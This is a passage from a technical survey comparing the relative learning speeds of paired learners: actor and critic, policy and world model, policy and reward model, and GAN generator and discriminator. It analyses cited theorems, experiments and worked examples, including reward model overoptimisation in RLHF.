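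Bringing the two timescales closer together can give a better bound. *Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2024) cites two analyses of actor-critic methods in which both learners move on the same timescale. These methods need only about $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples to reach error $\epsilon$, so halving the error takes about 4 times as much data. But neither analysis proves that the parameters converge with probability one, as the two-timescale theory does. All of these bounds are for the worst case, and a method with a better exponent may still train more slowly in practice.

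Panda and Bhatnagar (2026) show in *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* that, with high probability, a single run of a fast-critic method enters a region around the best policy parameters and never leaves it. The region's radius shrinks with the fourth root of the number of steps before the guarantee begins, down to a floor that depends partly on the critic's features. The proof assumes that performance is strongly concave in the policy's parameters and so has a single peak, which is rarely true of neural networks.

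In experiments on three small tasks, the distance to the estimated best parameters fell steadily. Those estimates were averages from long runs of the same algorithm, so the experiments show that the runs agree with one another, not that they find the best policy. *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) derives a rate for a version of Konda and Borkar's 1999 algorithm, which stores a separate value for every state. The critic-actor method reverses the speeds in that algorithm.

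### Reversing the speeds

A fast actor with a slow critic works like value iteration, another classical planning method. Value iteration keeps one estimate per state and repeatedly replaces it with the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted old estimate of the next state, without ever evaluating a policy in full. For the robot and its button, the estimates are 0, 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching 10. Pressing the button ranks as the best action from the first round, long before the estimate is accurate.

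Bhatnagar and colleagues call the reversed method critic-actor. It stores a value for every state and a preference for every action in every state, and the policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their preferences. The paper's version uses costs, but with rewards, a preference rises when the action's reward plus the discounted value of the next state exceeds $V(s)$, and falls when that sum is lower. Preferences stay between $-\theta_0$ and $\theta_0$.

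In a one-step task, three actions are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the critic's current estimate is 0.2. The fast actor soon raises the first two preferences to the cap and lowers the third to the floor. The policy's average reward is then about 0.75, and the critic's estimate slowly rises toward that. Once the estimate passes 0.5, the second action's reward is below it, so the actor sharply lowers that action's preference. The policy then almost always chooses the first action, and the estimate rises to just under 1.

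The convergence theorem covers discounted tasks with finitely many states and actions, and it requires training to keep updating every state and action often enough. For any tolerance, there is a cap high enough that the pair converges with probability one to policies whose value is within that tolerance of the optimum in every state. A finite cap leaves some randomness, though usually very little. With six actions and $\theta_0=5$, an action at the cap has a probability of about 99.98% when the others are at the floor. The theorem closely parallels Konda and Borkar's for the fast critic.

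Bhatnagar and colleagues compared a faster critic with a faster actor on grid worlds, in which a learner moves between cells. They ran each setting five times, with 100 million steps per run, and measured the distance between the critic's estimates and the optimal values. The table also gives the exponent that set how quickly each critic's step size shrank, because this may explain the results.

| States in the grid | Exponent of fast critic | Exponent of slow critic | Value error, fast critic | Value error, slow critic |
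|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 1 | 79.3 | 17.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 41.3 | 41.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 80.9 | 21.9 |
| 400 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 24.8 | 23.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 370.1 | 155.5 |

The slow critic is much more accurate in three of the five rows, but this seems to be because its step sizes shrank faster in those rows, not because it was slower than the actor. By the end of a run, an exponent of 0.55 leaves a step size of about 0.0005, while 0.95 leaves about 0.000002, which averages out far more noise. When both critics had the same exponent, their errors were nearly equal.

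The policies also performed almost equally well. Their average rewards differed by at most about 0.6, on values between 86 and 92, and the runs took about the same time. When Bhatnagar and colleagues replaced the table of values with linear features or a small neural network, the errors were again close. In a further comparison, critic-actor did better than actor-critic when both learners used linear approximation. With neural networks the two were similar, though actor-critic varied more between runs. Bhatnagar and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner between the two schemes".

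### The reversed order with approximate values

Large problems need a critic that generalises across states. A linear critic's update is simple when the policy is nearly constant, but the policy no longer is when the speeds are reversed. Panda and Bhatnagar proved in 2024 that a slow linear critic still converges in tasks where the goal is to maximise long-run average reward. The actor may have several local maxima for the same critic, so the proof has to follow a set of possible directions for the critic. The guarantee is also weaker than with a critic that stores values in a table. Training reaches a local maximum of the average reward, distorted by the limits of the critic's features, and the best available value estimate for that policy.

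Panda and Bhatnagar present their rate of close to $\epsilon^{-2}$ as an improvement on the $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ of Wu and colleagues, but $\epsilon$ is the critic's error in the first rate and the squared gradient of the policy's performance in the second. With exponents of 3/4 for the actor and 1/2 for the critic, Wu and colleagues' bound on the critic's error also corresponds to about $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples, although the policy then improves more slowly.

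The better rate also depends on the two speeds being almost equal. In the paper's example, the actor's step size shrinks with exponent 0.5 and the critic's with 0.51. If they start equal, the actor's is only 1.15 times the critic's after a million steps. Raising the critic's exponent to 0.7 would separate the speeds more clearly, but the same formula would bound the critic's error by about $t^{-0.1}$. Halving that bound takes roughly a thousand times as much data, so the theorem doesn't support making the actor much faster.

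One assumption, as printed, cannot hold for a policy that learns. It limits the difference between $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ for any two pairs of states and actions to a multiple of the distance between two parameter settings. If the settings are identical, the gradient must be the same for every action. But these gradients average to zero over the policy's actions, so each would have to be zero and training could never change the policy. A weaker version may be enough for the proof. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2025) weakens a key assumption of the earlier work and changes the step sizes, which brings the rate to $\epsilon^{-2}$ up to logarithmic factors.

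The 2024 experiments used three standard small tasks and ten random seeds. Panda and Bhatnagar report that critic-actor had the highest average reward on all three, "though by small margins". On Pendulum, it scored −6.30 against −6.45 for actor-critic, with standard errors of 0.41 and 0.32. It also trained in about half the time on two of the tasks. But when they reversed the speeds in PPO, the algorithm that trained InstructGPT, the fast-actor version scored slightly lower on all three tasks. Most of these differences in reward are too small to show which order is better.

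*Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2025) extends the tabular convergence argument to problems that end when the learner reaches a goal.

### What the fixed reward guarantees

With a table of values and a fixed reward, both orders aim at the same optimum. The optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$V^*(s)=\max_u\;\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma V^*(s')\mid s,u\big]$$

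which has exactly one solution and doesn't contain either learner's speed. A fast actor may rush toward a state that the critic overrates, but it then collects the real reward there, and the critic's estimate comes down. With approximate values the two orders may settle on different policies, but developers can still compare those policies by the reward they earn.

A learned reward removes this common target. If $r_\phi$ replaces $r$ in the equation, each setting of $\phi$ has its own optimal policy. The order of learning can then affect which setting training reaches, as it does in the padding game when the policy has foresight. The two orders would still lead to the same result if the reward model could represent people's preferences exactly and had enough data to determine them. The success of critic-actor therefore shows only that a fast policy can be safe when real rewards keep correcting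 the critic.

### Adding foresight to either learner

In *Stackelberg Actor-Critic*, Zheng, Fiez and colleagues (2021) trained the leader with the total derivative, which accounts for how the follower will respond, while the follower took ordinary gradient steps. They modified three existing algorithms in this way: basic actor-critic, whose critic evaluates the current policy; deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which learns from stored past experience; and soft actor-critic (SAC), which also learns from stored experience but rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied.

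Zheng and colleagues tested basic actor-critic only with the actor leading, since the critic's purpose there is to evaluate the actor. They tested DDPG and SAC both with the actor leading and with the critic leading, because a critic trained on stored data is less closely tied to the current policy. The tasks included CartPole, in which the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and the simulated walking robots Hopper and Walker2d.

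The experiments with basic actor-critic also varied the number of critic steps between actor steps. The best version on every task combined the total derivative with several critic steps. The total derivative assumes that the critic responds optimally, so it predicts the critic's actual response better when the critic has had time to adapt. On CartPole, the total derivative with one critic step even beat the ordinary method with 80, so extra critic steps there did not make up for an actor update that ignored the critic's response.

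With DDPG, the actor-leads version clearly beat the original on every task, and the critic-leads version beat the original overall but not on Walker2d. The gains over SAC were smaller. The actor-leads version did better than the critic-leads version in every experiment that compared them.

Zheng and colleagues explain this by the shapes of the two objectives. The critic minimises a squared error, which is bowl-shaped in its predictions, so a best response exists and gradient steps can approach it. Apart from the networks' own nonlinearity, the actor's objective is closer to a straight line, which has no peak inside the allowed range. SAC's bonus for varied choices curves the actor's objective, which fits the smaller gains with SAC. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it from other differences between the algorithms.

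The size of the foresight effect outside CartPole is also uncertain. To keep the matrix inversion in the total derivative stable, Zheng and colleagues added a constant to the diagonal of the follower's matrix of second derivatives. The constant was 0 on CartPole and 500 on the other tasks. In a direction where the follower's curvature is 5, adding 500 shrinks the extra term to about 1% of its full size, so some of those runs may have been close to the first-order approximation. Each leader update took about 15 times as long as an ordinary gradient update, but total training time only doubled because most of it was spent collecting experience.

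### Both orders in a one-step task

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the method with a one-step task. The policy picks a number $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and the true reward is $-\theta^2/5$, so the best choice is 0. The policy trains only on the critic's score, $w\theta$, where $w$ is a learned weight. Because there is no future reward to predict, the critic acts as a reward model trained on exact numerical labels. In the paper, ordinary gradient steps make $\theta$ and $w$ circle around zero before settling there, and using the total derivative removes the circling. The calculations that follow are not from the paper.

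A fast enough critic fits the current choice exactly before each policy step. Setting $w\theta=-\theta^2/5$ gives $w=-\theta/5$. With a step size of 0.5, the first-order approximation then moves the policy from $\theta$ to $\theta-0.5\times\theta/5=0.9\theta$. The critic's score is correct at $\theta$, but its slope is only half the true slope of $-2\theta/5$. The total derivative gives the full slope, so each step multiplies $\theta$ by 0.8. Starting from 1, the policy needs 44 steps to get below 0.01 with the first-order approximation and 21 with the total derivative.

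If the critic takes gradient steps instead of fitting exactly, its speed depends on where the policy is. With a learning rate of 0.5, one update closes a fraction $\theta^2$ of the gap between $w$ and its best response, which is the whole gap at $\theta=1$ but only 1% at $\theta=0.1$. The speed ratio can therefore change a hundredfold while both learning rates stay constant. As the policy approaches the optimum, the critic falls behind, so $w$ is still negative when $\theta$ reaches zero and the policy overshoots. This explains the circling.

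If the actor is fast instead, it moves to its best response, which is $\theta=1$ for any positive $w$ and $\theta=-1$ for any negative $w$. At $\theta=1$ the slow critic lowers $w$ toward −0.2, but as soon as $w$ falls below zero the policy jumps to −1, where the critic raises $w$ again. So $w$ stays near zero, the policy keeps jumping between 1 and −1, and the true reward stays at −0.2, the worst possible value.

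Pooling old data, a common remedy in model-based learning, doesn't help by itself. With equal numbers of observations at 1 and −1, the best-fitting weight is $w=0$, which gives every choice the same score, so the policy has no guidance. The critic also needs a nonlinear score, such as $w\theta+v\theta^2$. Fitting this score to the same pool gives $w=0$ and $v=-1/5$, which is exactly the true reward, and the fast actor then moves directly to 0.

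| Faster learner | Learned score | Data for each fit | Policy's choices | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | $w\theta$ | Latest choice | 1, 0.9, 0.81, … | Rises to 0 |
| Actor | $w\theta$ | Latest choice | Jumps between 1 and −1 | Stays at −0.2 |
| Actor | $w\theta$ | All choices | No preference, since $w=0$ | No guidance |
| Actor | $w\theta+v\theta^2$ | Latest choice, from scratch | 1, −0.5, 1, −0.5, … | −0.2, −0.05, … |
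| Actor | $w\theta+v\theta^2$ | All choices | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row shows why the better score also needs memory. One observation cannot determine two weights, so suppose each fit starts from scratch and picks the smallest weights that match the latest observation. An observation at $\theta=1$ gives $w=v=-0.1$, and that score peaks at −0.5. Fitting the observation at −0.5 gives a score that peaks at 1, and the cycle repeats forever. The weights themselves can provide the memory, without a pool of data. If each fit instead makes the smallest change to the previous weights that matches the new observation, the weights retain some information from earlier observations, and the choices go from 1 to −0.5, 0.06 and −0.007.

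A fast actor moves to wherever the score is highest, so the score must be right across the whole range. With a fast critic, the score only has to give the right direction near the current policy. The crude score $w\theta$ does so here partly because it happens to match the true reward at $\theta=0$, where both are zero whatever the value of $w$. One observation is therefore enough to set the slope, but it would not be if the score had an adjustable constant, $w\theta+c$.

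Varying the policy's choices fixes this. A line through the rewards at $\theta-0.1$ and $\theta+0.1$ has the true slope, $-2\theta/5$, and $\theta$ is then multiplied by 0.8 without using the total derivative. If the policy draws its choices from a normal distribution around $\theta$, the line also meets the condition on features given in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*.

A penalty for drifting from a reference policy, like the one in RLHF, can also stabilize the fast actor. Suppose the reference policy chooses $\theta=1$, and the policy's objective is $w\theta-0.1(\theta-1)^2$. The best response is now $1+5w$, limited to the allowed range, so it changes smoothly with $w$ instead of jumping. With the slow critic fitted only to the latest choice, the pair settles at $\theta=0.5$ and $w=-0.1$, where the true reward is −0.05. The fast critic with the first-order approximation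 settles at the same point. With the total derivative, the policy reaches $\theta=1/3$, which maximizes the true reward minus the penalty.

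## Model-based learning with the policy or the model as leader

The one-step task showed that a fast policy needs a learned score that is accurate far from the policy's current choices. Old data can help provide one. In model-based reinforcement learning, the policy practises inside a world model, where experience is plentiful, and the world model learns from a limited number of real trials. Choosing which of the two leads includes deciding how much old data to keep.

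Rajeswaran and colleagues describe this as a game between the two. Write $M$ for the real environment, $\hat M$ for the world model, and $J(\pi,\hat M)$ for the total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ collects inside the world model. The two objectives are

$$\max_\pi\;J(\pi,\hat M),\qquad \min_{\hat M}\;\ell(\hat M,\mu_M^\pi)$$

Here $\mu_M^\pi$ describes how often the policy visits each state and takes each action in the real environment, and $\ell$ is the model's average prediction error over those states and actions. In the paper's robot experiments, this is the squared error in predicting the next state.

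If the world model were accurate everywhere, any policy's simulated return would be close to its real one, and developers could train the model first and the policy afterwards. But for a walking robot, this would require data on every way the robot can fall over. Making the model accurate only in the states the policy visits takes less data.

### Three sources of lost performance

Suppose the policy could gain at most $\epsilon_\pi$ more return inside the world model, and the model's error on the states the policy visits is at most $\epsilon_M$ at every time step. Rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy in the real environment. Rajeswaran and colleagues prove that

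$$J(\pi^*,M)-J(\pi,M)\;\le\;\underbrace{\epsilon_\pi}_{\text{planning}}+\underbrace{\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon_M}}{(1-\gamma)^2}}_{\text{prediction}}+\underbrace{\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}\big(\mu_M^{\pi^*},\mu_{\hat M}^{\pi^*}\big)}_{\text{coverage}}$$

(The visit frequencies in the coverage term are discounted, like the rewards.)

The planning term is whatever the policy has failed to learn from its simulated practice. More computation reduces it.

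The prediction term comes from errors on familiar states. These errors accumulate because a slightly wrong prediction puts the simulated robot in a slightly wrong state for the next prediction. With $\gamma=0.9$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\epsilon_M=0.0001$, the term is 1.8, and returns can range from −10 to 10. With $\gamma=0.995$, the value in the experiments, the same error makes the term 796, which is larger than the whole range of possible returns, −200 to 200. The bound is therefore useful for identifying what can go wrong, but not for predicting how much performance a real robot will lose.

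The coverage term concerns states that the best policy would visit and the current one does not. $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Here it compares the states the best policy would actually visit with those the world model predicts it would visit. Neither player's training directly reduces this distance, because the model's data come from the current policy.

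Suppose a robot delivers parcels along a long corridor because its world model wrongly treats the door to a shorter route as locked. The policy is the best one possible inside the model, and the model predicts the long corridor perfectly, so the planning and prediction terms are both zero even though the robot never tries the door.

The proof splits the loss into three differences, which also show what kind of model error is likely to last:

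$$\big[J(\pi^*,M)-J(\pi^*,\hat M)\big]+\big[J(\pi^*,\hat M)-J(\pi,\hat M)\big]+\big[J(\pi,\hat M)-J(\pi,M)\big]$$

Suppose the short route is worth 8 but the model estimates it at 3, while the long route is worth 5 and the model estimates it correctly. The loss is then $5-2+0=3$. If the model had instead estimated the short route at 9, a well-trained policy would have tried it, and the real result would have corrected the model. Training therefore tends to expose overestimates, while underestimates can persist.

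A maze experiment in Balloch's *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2024) had a similar outcome. Lava was deadly at first but later became safe to cross, which opened a shortcut. Dreamer, which trains its policy inside a neural world model, never found the shortcut, but a method with a rule-based world model did. Dreamer probably missed it because its policy had learned to avoid lava and so collected no evidence that the lava had changed.

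Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest starting trials from a wider range of states to reduce the coverage term. The bound doesn't depend on whether the policy or the model led, because it applies to any pair close to equilibrium.

### The two algorithms

When the policy leads, the world model follows it closely. After an initial batch of 2,500 real steps, each round of the paper's practical algorithm goes as follows:

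1. Fit the world model to the latest 2,500 steps, with 100 passes through the data.
2. Improve the policy with four small steps inside the world model. Each step uses 200 simulated starting points and limits how much the policy can change.
3. Run the new policy in the real environment for about five episodes, or 1,000 steps if that is fewer. Add the results to the data and discard the oldest.

When the model leads, the policy adapts fully to the current model, which then changes cautiously:

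1. Collect 5,000 real steps with the initial policy and fit the first world model to them.
2. Optimise the policy inside the model, with 25 steps instead of four.
3. Run the new policy for about 20 episodes, or 3,000 steps if that is fewer, and add the results to all the earlier data.
4. Make ten passes through the whole pool to update the model, then return to step 2.

Both algorithms train four world models at once, because several models can fit the same data but make different predictions outside it. A policy that does well in all four is less likely to depend on one model's mistake.

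The leading model is slow mainly because each new batch is only a small part of its pool. It can still take more gradient steps per round than a fast model. With 200 examples per step, a slow model that makes ten passes through 50,000 examples takes 2,500 steps, while a fast model that makes 100 passes through 2,500 examples takes 1,250.

The policies' speeds also differ less than their step counts. The slow policy takes four steps per five real episodes, or 0.8 per episode. The fast policy takes 25 steps per 20 real episodes, or 1.25 per episode, which is only about one and a half times as many. The larger difference is that the fast policy takes its 25 steps in a row against an unchanged model.

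### Both learners slow or both fast

Rajeswaran and colleagues compared these algorithms with two that have no leader. In the first, the policy and the model each take one small step against the other's previous version. This makes poor use of real data, since an improved model could often guide several policy steps before the next trials. In the second, both move all the way to their best responses. The policy exploits the old model while the model fits the old policy's data, so each ends up suited to an outdated version of the other.

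The experiments used four simulated robots, with five random seeds per algorithm. A three-fingered claw turned a tap, a four-legged robot turned to face a given direction, an arm reached for points in space, and a hand with 24 joints rotated a pen. The goals changed between episodes, so the policies could not rely on memorising one movement.

| Order | World model's update | Policy's update | Result |
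|---|---|---|---|
| Policy leads | Close fit to recent data | Small | Stable and fastest |
| Model leads | Cautious fit to all data | Large | Stable, somewhat slower |
| No leader | Small | Small | Near 100% success eventually, but slow and erratic |
| No leader | Large | Large | No consistent progress |

Making either learner much faster than the other was therefore enough for stable learning on these tasks. But the paper describes a search for good settings only for the two leader-follower algorithms, and better tuning of the other algorithms might have narrowed the gap. Progress was also measured against the amount of real data, which puts the model-as-leader version at a disadvantage early on because it collects twice as much data before its first policy update and usually waits for larger batches afterwards.

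Rajeswaran and colleagues settled on moderate speeds in their search. When the policy led, they tried one, two, four and eight steps per round, and four worked best. When it followed, they tried 10, 25, 40 and 60, and chose 25 as a compromise between performance and computation.

On the tap task, the policy-as-leader version had the more accurate world model at first, but the model-as-leader version had overtaken it by the end of training. This is probably because the model-as-leader version pooled data from very different policies, so its data contained a wider variety of movements.

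### Changing the task during training

In one test on the reaching task, Rajeswaran and colleagues also changed the length of the forearm after 10,000 real steps of training, and the policy-as-leader version recovered faster. Within 2,500 steps of the change, its data contained nothing from the old arm, whereas a pool of all the data would still be half old after 10,000.

In the other test, the goals moved to a different region after 8,000 steps, and the model-as-leader version recovered faster. The arm still moved the same way, so all the old data remained correct and a broadly trained model could help the policy reach the new region. The policy could also change a lot in each round. The algorithms differ in both their data and their policy updates, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributed.

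Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, later tested both orders with a learned reward. Their policy had to imitate an expert after seeing only the states the expert passed through, without the expert's actions. A reward network learned to give the expert's states a score of $k$ and the policy's states a score of 0. If the expert visits a state with frequency $\rho^E$ and the policy with frequency $\rho^\pi$, the best-fitting score is

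$$R^*=\frac{k\,\rho^E}{\rho^E+\rho^\pi}$$

Sikchi and colleagues fitted this network closely to the current policy's data when the policy led, and used data from every policy so far when the reward led.

The choice of data can change the score considerably. Suppose $k=1$ and the expert visits a state 20% of the time, the current policy 30%, and all the policies so far 5% on average. The state's score is 0.4 with the recent data and 0.8 with the pool. A policy that matched the expert would get 0.5 in every state, so the score from the recent data correctly discourages further visits, while the score from the pool still encourages them.

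This lag did little harm to the final policies. Sikchi and colleagues trained six simulated walking, running and swimming robots, with five runs each. The policy-as-leader and reward-as-leader versions both reached between 87% and 101% of the expert's performance, and each scored higher than the other on three robots.

The difference appeared when the task changed. After 100,000 steps of training a one-legged hopping robot, Sikchi and colleagues replaced the demonstrations of forward hopping with backward ones, and the policy-as-leader version adapted faster. When they instead made the robot 20% heavier, the reward-as-leader version adapted faster.

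This result only appears to contradict the earlier study, because the two studies trained different functions. In the earlier study, the policy-as-leader version adapted better to a changed body and the model-as-leader version to a changed goal. A world model predicts how the body moves, so a new forearm makes its old data wrong, whereas a reward network estimates what the expert wants, which stays the same when the robot is heavier.

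| Learned function | What changed | Did old data become wrong? | Faster to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Forearm length | Yes | Policy leads, recent data |
| World model | Region of the goals | No | Model leads, pooled data |
| Reward network | Direction of hopping | Yes | Policy leads, recent data |
| Reward network | Robot's mass | No | Reward leads, pooled data |

In all four tests, recent data worked better when the change made old data wrong, and pooled data worked better when it didn't. The evidence is limited, with only one simulated robot in each study, and it is stronger on the choice of data than on policy speed. Sikchi and colleagues' two procedures have the same steps except that one discards old data and the other keeps it. When they gave the policy many more updates under a fixed reward, it learned less efficiently.

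### What this suggests for reward models

A reward model's old data become wrong when human standards change. Suppose a company has 40,000 comparisons between long and short answers, and labellers chose the longer answer 80% of the time. The company then asks for more concise answers, and in 10,000 new comparisons labellers choose the longer one only 20% of the time. The longer answer is still preferred in 68% of all the comparisons, so a reward model fitted to the combined data keeps rewarding length. Lowering that share to 50% would take 40,000 new comparisons.

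The company could discard the old comparisons, as the policy-as-leader algorithm does, or count each new one more than four times as heavily as an old one. It could also ask people to judge the old replies again by the new standards, which would keep the broad coverage while replacing the outdated judgments. A robot's recorded movements can't be relabelled this way, because finding out how the new arm would have moved requires another trial.

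A new kind of prompt may be more like the change of goals. If a chatbot starts receiving more legal questions and people still value accuracy and clear explanations, the old comparisons are still correct, and a broadly trained reward model could guide a large policy update. But the resemblance depends on how general the learned preferences are. The robot arm obeyed the same physics in the new region, whereas a good legal answer may need qualifications that labellers disliked in casual conversation. The reward model would then need new comparisons, no matter how much old data it has.

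In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested recent and pooled data with language models. In each of four rounds, they fitted a reward model and then trained a policy for 6,000 steps. A larger reward model with seven billion parameters labelled replies to 1,000 instructions per round in place of humans. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models in the main comparison had 70 million.

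Reward models fitted to all the rounds produced better policies than those fitted only to the latest round, according to the simulated labeller. But a sample from all the rounds, the size of a single round, was only slightly better than the latest data alone. By the fourth round the full pool was four times as large as either alternative, so most of its advantage probably came from having more comparisons. Each version had eight random seeds, except the one with only the latest data, which had four.

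The simulated labeller never changed its standards, so old comparisons stayed correct and the result fits the pattern from the robots. The result gives no evidence about what to do when people change their minds. Every version also trained the policy for a long time between refits, so the experiment compares data choices within the fast-policy order but doesn't compare that order with its opposite.

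### Where the analogy breaks

Rajeswaran and colleagues assumed the reward was known. They also tried learning it and found almost no difference, because rewards such as the distance from a fingertip to its target are easy to learn. Errors in their world model could therefore affect only how a policy tried to reach its goal, whereas errors in a reward model change the goal itself.

The three-part split of lost performance still works for a reward model. Let $U(\pi)$ be the average true usefulness of a policy's replies and $r(\pi)$ their average score. Leaving out the KL penalty,

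$$U(\pi^*)-U(\pi)=\underbrace{\big[U(\pi^*)-r(\pi^*)\big]}_{\text{best replies underrated}}+\underbrace{\big[r(\pi^*)-r(\pi)\big]}_{\text{score still to gain}}+\underbrace{\big[r(\pi)-U(\pi)\big]}_{\text{current replies overrated}}$$

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the total, because the constant cancels between the first and last brackets. Long training against a fixed reward model reduces the middle bracket but can make the last one much larger, which is called overoptimisation. Refitting the reward model often on the current policy's replies limits the last bracket. A varied pool of comparisons is more likely to help with the first, since it may include good replies that the current policy no longer writes.

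Real trials corrected the robots' world models automatically, while a reward model needs new labels from people, who can miss the same flaws it misses. Each refit of a world model used thousands of correct examples, so the experiments didn't test fast refitting on a few unreliable labels.

Learning from a fixed set of recorded movements is closer to RLHF between rounds of labelling, because no new trials correct the world model. Methods for this setting usually train several world models first and reduce the policy's reward where the models are uncertain. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adapts the world model as the policy learns. It treats the two as players in a Stackelberg game and uses the total derivative for the leader, whereas Rajeswaran and colleagues used only the first-order approximation.

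A more accurate world model may not lead to a better policy. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys evidence that a model's predictive accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the actions chosen with it. For example, a model can lower its average error by predicting a robot's shadow well while getting the robot's grip slightly wrong. Researchers call this objective mismatch. Making the model learn faster doesn't remove the mismatch, because the model only reaches the same unsuitable target sooner.

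Lambert and Calandra argue in *The Alignment Ceiling* that the problem is more complicated in RLHF. Developers fit the reward model to a fixed set of preference data that may not match what users want, and they judge the finished policy with separate evaluations. The reward model, the policy's training and those evaluations can each be mismatched with the other two.

Recovery may also be harder for a language model than for the robot arm. In one of Wolf and colleagues' comparisons, each round continued training the previous round's policy rather than restarting from the original. That policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, even though they had refitted the reward model on new data. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the policy's replies. When replies vary little, even an accurate reward model has few better ones to reinforce.

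## Generative adversarial networks and the faster discriminator

Refitting a reward model to the policy's latest replies requires new human judgments. A generative adversarial network (GAN) needs none, because the training program can label each image as real or generated according to its source. Researchers have therefore been able to try many speed ratios at little expense.

Write $G_\theta(z)$ for the image that the generator makes from a list of random numbers $z$, and $D_\phi(x)$ for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image $x$ is real. In the original version, both networks train on one objective, which the generator lowers and the discriminator raises:

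$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D_\phi(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D_\phi(G_\theta(z))\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over real images. The generator corresponds to the policy, and the discriminator to a reward model. The discriminator's score is a proxy for how real an image looks, which nobody can write as a formula.

GANs differ from a policy and reward model trained together in two ways. A generator gets a gradient from the discriminator for each pixel, while a language model usually gets only scores for the replies it sampled. The original GAN objective is also zero-sum, so the first-order approximation is exact wherever the discriminator has settled. A generator therefore gets the full benefit of leading just by moving slowly, unlike the policy in the padding game.

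### Separate learning rates

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, gave the discriminator and the generator separate learning rates. They argue that the discriminator has to learn a new pattern before the generator can learn it from the discriminator. If the generator changes too fast, it keeps pushing the discriminator into new regions without using what the discriminator has already learned.

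The proof applies two-timescale stochastic approximation, with the discriminator as the fast learner. It makes the usual assumptions about step sizes, noise and bounded parameters, and also requires the gradients to change smoothly with the parameters. This excludes networks built from ReLUs, a common unit whose output has a sharp bend. The standard argument needs each network to have a single point where it settles, but this version allows several.

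The pair then converges with probability one to what the paper calls a local Nash equilibrium, where neither network can reduce its loss by changing its own parameters slightly, though a large change might still help. Training also has to start close enough to the equilibrium to be drawn to it. The theorem doesn't specify how close that is, and it doesn't cover the quality of the images.

### Which network had the higher rate

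People often cite the paper as evidence for giving the discriminator the higher learning rate, but its results are mixed. Heusel and colleagues tested DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, and WGAN-GP, which uses a different loss. They scored images with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a pretrained network finds in generated and real images. They scored text by comparing how often short character sequences (n-grams) occur in generated and real samples. Lower scores are better on both measures.

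| Network and data | Discriminator's rate | Generator's rate | Score, separate rates | Score, single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CelebA faces | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 objects | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, SVHN house numbers | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, LSUN bedrooms | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 57.5 | 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 objects | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
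| WGAN-GP, LSUN bedrooms | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 9.5 | 20.5 |
| WGAN-GP, text, 4-grams | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| WGAN-GP, text, 6-grams | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The generator had the higher rate in all four DCGAN experiments, by a factor of between 5 and 50. (The scores for faces and house numbers are identical, so one pair may be a copying error.)

The discriminator did have the higher learning rate in the separate-rate version of WGAN-GP, but it took fewer steps. It took one step per generator step at three times the generator's rate, while the discriminator in the single-rate version took five steps for images and ten for text. Multiplying the ratio of the rates by the ratio of the steps gives a rough relative speed of 3 with separate rates and 5 or 10 with a single rate. By that measure, every separate-rate version in the table had a slower discriminator, relative to its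 generator, than the single-rate version it beat.

Heusel and colleagues say this doesn't contradict their theory, because the theory concerns how much the generator's updates disturb the discriminator. That depends on the loss, the architecture and the size of the error signals as well as the learning rates. In one DCGAN run with equal rates, the discriminator's loss fell while the generator's rose. The discriminator may therefore have been the faster learner in practice even with a lower rate, but the experiments don't measure this directly. As Fiez and Ratliff (2020) point out in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, the experiments also used constant learning rates, although the theorem requires shrinking ones.

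The gains are still substantial in several rows. For example, all the single-rate DCGAN runs on faces and bedrooms eventually diverged. But tuning two rates gives more chances to find a good setting than tuning one. The results support tuning the rates separately and do not establish which one should be higher.

### A threshold in a two-variable game

The theorem needs a speed ratio that grows without limit, which no real training run has. Fiez and Ratliff asked whether a fixed ratio can be enough. One part of an example in their paper reduces to a game with two numbers. The generator chooses $x$ to lower $f$, and the discriminator chooses $y$ to raise it:

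$$f(x,y)=-x^2-2xy-\tfrac12y^2$$

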